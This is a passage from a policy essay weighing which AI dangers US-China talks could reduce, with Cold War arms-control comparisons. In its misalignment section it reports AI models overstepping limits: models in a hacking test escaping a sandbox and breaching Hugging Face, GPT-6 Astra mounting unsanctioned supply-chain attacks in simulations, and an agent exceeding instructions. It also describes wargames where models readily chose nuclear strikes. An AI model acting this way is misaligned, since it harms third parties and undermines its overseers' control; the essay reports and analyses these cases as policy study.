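Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. The security company Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find flaws in real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. None of these tests covers the last step of an attack on a power station, which is getting from the company's computers to the machinery.

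The public also can't use the versions AISI tested, because AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards disabled. A terrorist group would more likely use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In AISI's evaluations, such models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in 2026. AISI cautions that these gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, and with a similar lag, a group could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on its own computers during 2027, and no company could cut off its access.

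Both countries are exposed to this, and each depends partly on the other's developers. American companies mostly keep their best models private, while China has embraced open ones, as Project Syndicate's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* points out. Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, and Beijing can't make an American company protect its models from theft. Officials could usefully discuss how to test models before release and keep them secure. According to Brookings, the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described in May 2026 has the same purpose. But each government also hacks the other and wants strong cyber models for its own agencies, so its officials would find it hard to say much about a model's abilities without hinting at how their own spies use it.

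### Novel bioweapons

Sullivan writes of "novel bioweapons that evade detection or treatment". To make and use any biological weapon, a group has to choose an organism, obtain or build it, grow it, and release it so that it infects people. A model could help with planning and with troubleshooting failed experiments, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. Much of the debate is about how far a chatbot can make up for a lack of what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice.

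The largest public experiment on this took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

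The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI got somewhat further through most of the procedures, though. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

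This surprised people who had looked only at written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, a co-author of the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a high score on a virology exam was a poor predictor of how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

A later analysis changes what the trial implies about today's models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original coding suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and that most of them then failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.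 So up to 41% of beginners with a workable plan managed the laboratory step, although these may have been the most able participants. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Other evidence also suggests that a repeat of the trial would find a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers tasks done entirely on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on these tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release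 Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts average 21.6%. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in performance from earlier models, but found that an early version's built-in refusals were weak when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI corrected this before release.

No one has yet published a laboratory trial with models from late 2026, so evidence that AI can help a beginner complete the practical work is still missing. Sullivan's word "novel" makes his claim harder to support, because the 2025 trial was about reproducing something known, and designing a new organism that defeats medicine would be far more demanding. However, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Trained scientists are also a concern, since they would not face the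 obstacle that stopped most people in the trial. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development", though that wording leaves their intentions open.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The mid-2025 trial makes an effect of that size unlikely for the models of the time, but it can't rule one out for current models.

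A contagious disease would threaten both countries wherever it began, and neither government would gain if a terrorist group had one. This makes biology an easier subject for talks than hacking, where both governments have something to hide. Talks could help them agree on similar tests and safeguards, so that a group turned away by companies in one country can't simply use a model from the other. Much of the protection would still come from laws that each country can pass on its own. Talks would add most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

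### Disinformation and armed drones

AI can write propaganda in any language at almost no cost and adapt it to each reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The conversations changed opinions more than a written message did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But a real campaign first has to get people's attention, which researchers in an experiment already have. Nobody has shown that AI content has destabilised a government, and Meta found that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the major elections of 2024.

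The United States and China each worry mostly about the other's disinformation. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had shut down accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that used its models for covert influence campaigns. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had secretly spread doubts about Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic. The two governments also disagree about what counts as disinformation, since Beijing censors much that Americans regard as ordinary political speech. Officials could discuss disinformation for years without making either country safer from it.

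With drones, AI mainly removes the need for a pilot. Defenders often stop a drone by jamming its radio link. A drone that can recognise its target by camera doesn't need the link, and one person could launch many. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. The operation is good evidence for Sullivan's claim that drones can strike almost anywhere with little notice. It is weaker evidence about terrorists or AI, because a state's security service planned it for over a year and pilots flew the drones with only some help from AI. A terrorist group would still have to get explosives and avoid the police, and AI helps little with either.

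An attack of this kind could happen in either country, but it would normally be a domestic matter. The main reason to discuss it with Beijing is that Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones, so China could require limits on what the drones can do. A trade or aviation official could raise that without any wider dialogue on AI.

### Accidental military escalation

An accidental clash could begin without involving nuclear weapons. Suppose a Chinese and an American naval drone meet in the South China Sea, and one wrongly classifies the other's turn as an attack and fires. The other side's commanders see a hostile act and can't tell that nobody ordered it. Their AI system, which combines data from many sensors, rates a second attack as likely and recommends a quick response. Each step leaves people less time to find out what happened, and each government's response looks deliberate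 to the other.

The first step has happened with older technology. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles, and American batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. People were formally in charge but had only seconds to overrule the system. Both aircraft were on the same side as the batteries, so the deaths did not lead to retaliation.

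For the later steps, researchers have to rely on simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players secretly chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended.

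The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games in which it used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 14%, through simulated accidents | None | 7%, by choice |

None of the models made a concession, although eight of the available actions would have allowed one. Threats were more likely to provoke the opponent than to make it back down. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. It rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit. The two accidents that led to all-out war most closely match Sullivan's worry. In both, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, which the simulated malfunction then escalated.

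A larger study makes these tendencies look less stable. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Chinese models had both the lowest rate (Baidu's ERNIE) and the highest (Zhipu's GLM), so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how often it chooses nuclear options. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. When Jensen and colleagues asked a question five times, changing only the order of the options, the model gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases.

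These studies show how particular models respond to particular prompts, and how small changes can alter the response. That matters to an officer who might consult such a model, because unstable advice is dangerous even if it is moderate on average. The studies can't show how likely a war is. Payne's games had winners and losers, which rewards aggression, and the models had no population to protect and no human advisers to argue with them. He also built the deadlines into certain scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no correct answer, and they warn that a fixed list may leave out what a model would otherwise have recommended. All the models tested are now several generations old.

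No government has said that it plans to let a model decide on nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. There is little public evidence of how much the American and Chinese armed forces use AI for the warnings and advice that reach those humans.

Talks would help more here than with anything else on the list, because the danger is largely that the two governments will misunderstand each other. An American commander who knows that a type of Chinese drone can fire without an order has a reason to wait before treating a shot as an act of war. Officials could exchange that kind of information without giving up any weapons, but they would have to reveal something about how their forces work, and each military benefits from keeping the other uncertain. A government could also abuse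 the understanding by passing off a deliberate provocation as a malfunction.

### A market crash caused by AI trading

Sullivan writes that AI trading could crash a market if there is no "adequate firewalling", by which he presumably means barriers that stop trouble from spreading. A crash could happen if many firms used similar models trained on similar data. Bad news would then lead the models to sell at the same time, and the falling prices would trigger more selling, possibly before a person could step in.

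Ordinary software has already caused something similar. On 6 May 2010, an automated program sold a very large number of futures contracts in a volatile American market. Other automated traders rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, then withdrew from the market. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% at its lowest point and recovered most of that within the hour. Regulators have since tightened the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast.

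The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that wide use of the same models and data could make markets move together. It also warned that finance could come to depend on a few AI suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025) raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Both institutions were reasoning about what could happen, and neither had a case of a modern AI model causing a crash.

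One central bank experiment suggests that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic study of herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than humans had and relied more on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. In a 2024 survey of financial companies by British regulators, only 2% of the uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. Both findings may soon be out of date as AI agents improve.

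A crash on Wall Street would hurt China through trade and confidence, but China's capital controls would shield its markets from some of the damage. Talks between the two countries would help a little, mainly by letting regulators compare what they see. Regulators can already do this through the Financial Stability Board, to which both countries belong, so Sullivan's proposal for senior talks on AI would add little.

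### Harm from a misaligned system

Sullivan introduces misalignment with the words "looking further ahead", but by the end of 2026 there had already been real incidents on a small scale. The usual explanation is that developers reward a model during training for getting results, and it may learn to get them in ways the developers would have forbidden. This does little harm while the model only answers questions, but it matters more when the model works as an agent that can use computers and act alone for hours. If it is also good at hacking, it may get past the barriers around it. To cause a catastrophe, it would also have to keep running after people tried to stop it and gain enough money, computers or influence to do damage on a large scale.

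The most serious public incident began as a test at OpenAI. According to Project Syndicate, researchers were measuring the hacking ability of two frontier models and had temporarily disabled many of the models' safeguards. They ran the models in a sandbox, which should have kept them off the open internet. The test led to a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later wrote that Astra, then its upcoming model, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", which implies that other models were.

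Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen related behaviour. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people will install. AISI has also published an incident report on an AI agent that went beyond its instructions during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations.

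These incidents meet Sullivan's definition of misalignment, because the models' makers clearly didn't intend an attack on another company. A sceptic would still have good reason to doubt a forecast of catastrophe. The incidents arose from hacking tests in which OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and asked the models to find weaknesses, so a model that attacked the wrong computer was taking its assigned task too far. That is very different from a system with hostile aims of its own, and none of the incidents came close to "grievous harm to humanity". However, the Zero Energy result shows that hacking ability, one of the things a worse incident would require, increased greatly during the year.

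The Hugging Face breach shows how misalignment in one country could affect the other. If the next victim were a Chinese bank, its investigators would trace the attack to an American company's computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick, credible warning could prevent a crisis.

Talks can't solve the technical problem, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a powerful model will pursue the aims its makers intended. They could still spread knowledge of what goes wrong and how to test for it, which neither government has much reason to keep from the other. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the two governments need a serious conversation about losing control of frontier models, though it admits that the lack of trust makes this look futile. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan,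 2026) recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". The pressure to move quickly is a harder problem, because each country's companies fear that extra caution will make them lose the lead, and exchanging test results would not remove that fear.

### Ranking the dangers

The table below ranks the dangers by how well each passes the two tests. A separate column shows the strength of the evidence, because ranking by evidence would give a different order.

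| Rank | Danger | Threatens both? | Would talking reduce it? | Evidence in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accidental escalation | Yes, by definition | Yes, if the armed forces take part | Real accidents with older systems; simulations for the rest |
| 2 | Bioweapons | Yes, if contagious | Partly, through similar safeguards | Growing, but no laboratory trial of current models |
| 3 | Misaligned system | Yes | Partly, through warnings and shared tests | Real but small incidents |
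| 4 | Cyberattacks by non-state groups | Yes | Partly, but both governments hack | Strong for company networks |
| 5 | Market crash | Yes, unequally | A little, and regulators already meet | Mostly theory |
| 6 | Armed drones | Yes, but separately | A little, through trade rules | Strong for drones, weak for AI's part in them |
| 7 | Disinformation | Yes, mostly from each other | Hardly | Mixed |

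The middle rankings are debatable. Cyberattacks would rank first on strength of evidence, and someone who expects open-weight models to catch up within a year could reasonably rank them second. They rank fourth here because the two governments are each other's main opponents in cyberspace, whereas neither wants an epidemic or an AI system that nobody controls.

The evidence about AI's part in accidental escalation is among the weakest. Accidental escalation still comes first because the two governments give up little by talking about it, and only they can clear up the misunderstanding behind it. If this is right, military officers are the most useful people to include in the talks, but neither government listed one in its delegation to Geneva in 2024.

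## How far does the comparison with nuclear arms control hold?

Sullivan keeps two ideas from the nuclear comparison: that superpowers bear responsibility for dangerous technology, and that enemies reached agreements even "at the very height of the Cold War". Few people would dispute the first. The history supports the second less than he suggests, because the agreements took years and negotiators reached them by leaving out the issues they found hardest.

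### Three Cold War agreements

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition. SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ended in 1972 with limits on missiles and on defences against them. During those talks, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. The dates and terms below come mainly from *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* by Kimball and Boese (2003), FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

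| Agreement | First proposed | Signed | Main terms | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955, as a ban on all tests | 5 August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Underground tests |
| Agreement on accidental war | During the talks that opened in November 1969 | 30 September 1971 | Each side guards against accidental or unauthorised use and warns the other of dangerous incidents | Any limit on weapons |
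| SALT I | January 1964 | 26 May 1972 | A cap on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers | Bombers, mobile missiles and the number of warheads on each missile |

Negotiators argued over the test ban for years before finishing it in ten days. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil who could tell underground explosions from earthquakes, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 Moscow would accept two or three inspections a year, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. In July Khrushchev agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban, as Washington had suggested several times since 1959. That removed the need for inspectors, because explosions in the open air could be detected without them.

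Fear also helped bring about the limited test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and people around the world were angry about radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes another shared motive, to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington worried most about China. Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Beijing saw the Soviet part in the talks as directed against China. A Chinese official may therefore react coolly when Sullivan praises the superpowers for their responsible conduct in those years.

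SALT I took two and a half years of formal talks, and the leaders themselves had to break a deadlock in 1971. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, so both had something to gain from a freeze. Both also had satellites that could count launchers. The Soviet Union kept an estimated 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles against 1,054 for the United States, which had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the freeze insignificant as arms control, in contrast to the treaty on missile defences. That treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, and later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

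Sullivan is right that rivals can reach agreement while they remain hostile. President Richard Nixon went to Moscow to sign SALT I only weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet supplies arrived. But a single incident could delay agreement for years. In May 1960 negotiators were close to a partial test ban, but they lost the chance when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In August 1968, seven weeks after the two governments had agreed to hold arms talks, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks didn't open until November 1969.

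Delays like these would matter more with AI. During SALT I, the Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew by about half. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably kept doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's figure, it would grow more than eighty-fold over two and a half years of talks. Missile numbers and task lengths measure different things, and nobody knows whether the AI trend will last. Still, the AI systems covered by an agreement could easily have stopped mattering by the time negotiators finish it.

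The quickest cooperation of the period happened without a treaty. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it, since Americans were safer if a Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile without orders. The 1971 agreement served the same interest. Each country promised to keep improving its safeguards, to tell the other at once about an unexplained nuclear incident, and to give notice of certain missile launches in the other's direction.

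That agreement is a better model for Sullivan's proposal than the treaties he seems to have in mind. It was meant to reduce risk, took less than two years and did not require either side to give up a weapon. Sullivan overlooks this Cold War precedent when he writes that AI needs "more innovative approaches than arms control".

The record with China itself is thinner. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts how the two countries began to work together on nuclear science, power and safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. But when China sought American help with weapon locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused, for fear of revealing too much about American designs. Ten years ago the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit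 group, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, and it is working to keep experts outside government talking. If rivalry can end official talks about keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, which both countries want, a shared interest won't be enough to protect talks about AI.

The test ban also shows how a small first step can reduce pressure for a second. Kimball and Boese point out that the public pressed less for a full ban once the most visible explosions had stopped. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and testing continued for three more decades. Diplomats completed a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and it is still not in force. Someone who wants strict limits on AI could reasonably fear that a modest agreement would reduce pressure for them in the same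 way.

Timing is another difficulty for Sullivan. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The test ban fits that argument, since it came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But the negotiators could finish quickly in 1963 because the Americans and British had already proposed a limited ban during the years of failed talks and knew what it would contain. That is a good reason to start AI talks before a crisis, even if they produce little at first.

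### The line between peaceful and military use

Sullivan thinks AI has no equivalent of the "fairly straightforward line" he sees between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries don't cross that line by diverting civil nuclear material to bombs.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology has never been as clear as Sullivan suggests. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and a country that has made reactor fuel has already done roughly two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful explosion, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

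Commercial projects have raised similar problems. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* examines GE Hitachi's plan to enrich uranium with lasers. Officials had to consider whether a profitable plant would encourage other states to copy the method, and whether the company could keep the details secret for decades. If the US government refused a licence, the Australian inventors might take the technology elsewhere. People now make almost the same arguments about releasing powerful AI models.

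Governments made the line between civilian and military nuclear uses clearer by adding rules. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains that countries receiving American nuclear material must accept IAEA safeguards and promise not to enrich, reprocess or pass on the material without American consent. Sullivan treats the clarity of this line as inherent in nuclear technology, when it is the result of decades of policy.

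His basic point about AI still holds, though. A nuclear bomb needs a physical ingredient that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough that a country might be able to make one. A harmful use of AI has no comparable ingredient. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could use the same model and ask it similar questions. Whether the use is harmful depends on who is asking, what they intend and which safeguards the developer has put in place, and someone who steals or downloads the model can remove the safeguards. Advanced chips are physical and scarce, but counting them wouldn't reveal what a model is for. Any line for AI would therefore have to depend mainly on access and safeguards, which are much easier to change than a stock of uranium.

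### Dangers that neither government intends

Sullivan writes that threats from non-state groups and misaligned systems present "different challenges and opportunities" for diplomacy, but he doesn't explain the opportunities. The most obvious is a common interest, since each government benefits when the other takes precautions against a terrorist with a virus or an AI system outside anyone's control. In nuclear arms control, a limit on missiles that reassured one superpower often made the other feel weaker. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger, argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals into talks.

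Recent diplomacy gives this some support, since the protocol Bessent described in May 2026 was about non-state actors. According to Brookings, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to an official dialogue. It is unclear from that confirmation whether Beijing had accepted non-state actors as the subject.

The Cold War also shows that rivals need to agree on who their common enemy is before they can work together against it. In 1989 ten Soviet and ten American specialists urged their governments to cooperate to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Kremlin Urged to Unite in Terror Fight*. By then the Cold War was nearly over, and for decades each superpower had armed groups that the other regarded as terrorists. American and Chinese officials would presumably agree about a cult that was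 trying to make a virus, but they would find it harder to agree about hackers whom one government secretly tolerates or pays.

Sullivan overstates how new the problem of misalignment is. It resembles the unauthorised launch of a missile, because in both cases a dangerous system does something its owners didn't order. The State Department's account of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war describes concern about technical malfunction, human failure and unauthorised action, none of which is a deliberate threat by a state.

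American officials in 1962 had a lock for nuclear weapons to describe, but no one has an equivalent for AI. Governments might also hesitate to share good research, because a method that makes a model follow its makers' intentions more reliably also makes it a better product and a more dependable weapon. And a government that considers a rogue AI system far-fetched has little reason to give anything up to prevent one. The conversation about loss of control that the Center for American Progress recommended could at least show how seriously each side takes the danger.

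On balance, this difference is the best reason to think that AI talks could go better than arms control did.

### Companies hold the technology

Private firms helped build American nuclear weapons as contractors, but the government owned the weapons, decided how many to make and controlled the secrets by law. AI companies decide for themselves what to train and when to sell it. Sullivan told Axios in January 2025 that the government would somehow have to join forces with them to protect the American lead and shape global rules. In his essay, he asks only that a wider range of people take part in talks on AI risk.

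During 2026 many people inside these companies asked for restraint. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Automated research means using AI to develop better AI, which could make progress much faster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk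 assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

A president who wanted limits on AI today would have the support of some of its leading developers, which has no close parallel in nuclear history. The American weapons laboratories pressed Kennedy to keep testing, and the physicist Edward Teller, a former director of one of them, campaigned against the test ban.

That support warrants caution, partly because strict rules can protect established companies from smaller competitors. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese readers can see both arguments,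 and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause as part of the company's long-term effort to build a story about AI safety. Americans have doubts too, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

By the companies' own reasoning, a pause would still need government involvement. A laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors without making the world much safer. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes Anthropic's requirements for a meaningful pause: several leading laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had. CFR calls this "an extremely complex process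 of AI arms control". American companies can't negotiate such a deal with Chinese ones on their own, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products might break competition law.

Private ownership creates a bigger problem than Sullivan acknowledges. Adding executives to the talks would improve officials' technical knowledge but wouldn't give them power over the companies. Kennedy could halt American nuclear tests by ordering his own government to stop. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress for a law that would let Washington block a dangerous training run. Until such a law exists, American negotiators can offer Beijing little beyond information and whatever the companies will do voluntarily.

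### An agreement for an unknown technology

Sullivan writes that a nuclear detonation might be slightly bigger or smaller, but "you basically knew what you were dealing with". This is a poor description of the 1950s. The designers of Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons (ADST, 2016), about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one man's death.

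By 1963, however, both governments understood fairly well what a bomb could do, so they were negotiating after the largest surprises had passed. Experts on AI disagree about whether its largest surprise is still to come. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology", which organisations will take decades to absorb because people, laws and working habits change slowly. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within a few years. Amodei is closer to the second group. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

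Which agreement makes sense depends on which forecast is right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while allowing current applications to continue. If AI is a normal technology, this would sacrifice years of useful progress to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, but a protocol on best practices would be far too weak if superintelligence is close.

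Some measures make sense under either forecast. Governments could report serious AI incidents to each other, agree on tests for dangerous abilities and help companies protect their models from theft. All three would reduce ordinary misuse and give officials earlier warning if progress became very fast. Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" is also attractive because it is modest enough to suit several possible futures.

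The two governments could also make conditional commitments, such as agreeing now that if a model passes a specified test, senior officials will meet within days and the developer will delay the next stage of training. Such a promise would require almost nothing of either government if no model ever passed. IFP similarly urges Washington to use its dialogue with China to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. But tests go out of date, and a government whose company is ahead has an incentive to dispute the result.

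An AI agreement could borrow from SALT I, whose freeze on missile launchers lasted only five years because both sides saw it as a way to limit competition while they negotiated something better. An AI agreement could expire after a year, which would force officials to revisit it as the technology changed. This would also answer the objection that governments should wait until they know what they are regulating. Sullivan has since taken his interest in planning for different futures further, discussing on PBS eight scenarios he wrote with Tal Feldman, a former Biden administration colleague.

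### Are two countries enough?

Sullivan proposes talks between the two AI superpowers. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a much wider agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both superpowers, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

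- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and governments and companies keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is much broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The proposal is still an outline. AISI is due to publish suggested international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

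Other countries have a strong claim to take part, because AI made in the United States or China can harm them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Burnham as saying there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, though the investigation was still under way. AISI had also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

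Some of these countries also have things the superpowers need. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Britain's AISI has unusual experience testing frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate.

The history of the nuclear test ban supports including other countries in AI talks. Britain helped to propose the limited version of the ban in 1961, and its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, took part in the secret exchanges that revived the talks in 1963. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Countries that see an agreement as a way to keep them behind have little reason to respect it. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could face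 the same problem if a company in a third country published a powerful model that anyone could download.

Large meetings have their own drawbacks. China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, then accepted a narrower commitment in Lima two months later. The whole G20 would probably have to agree on vaguer language than two governments could negotiate alone. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to take part.

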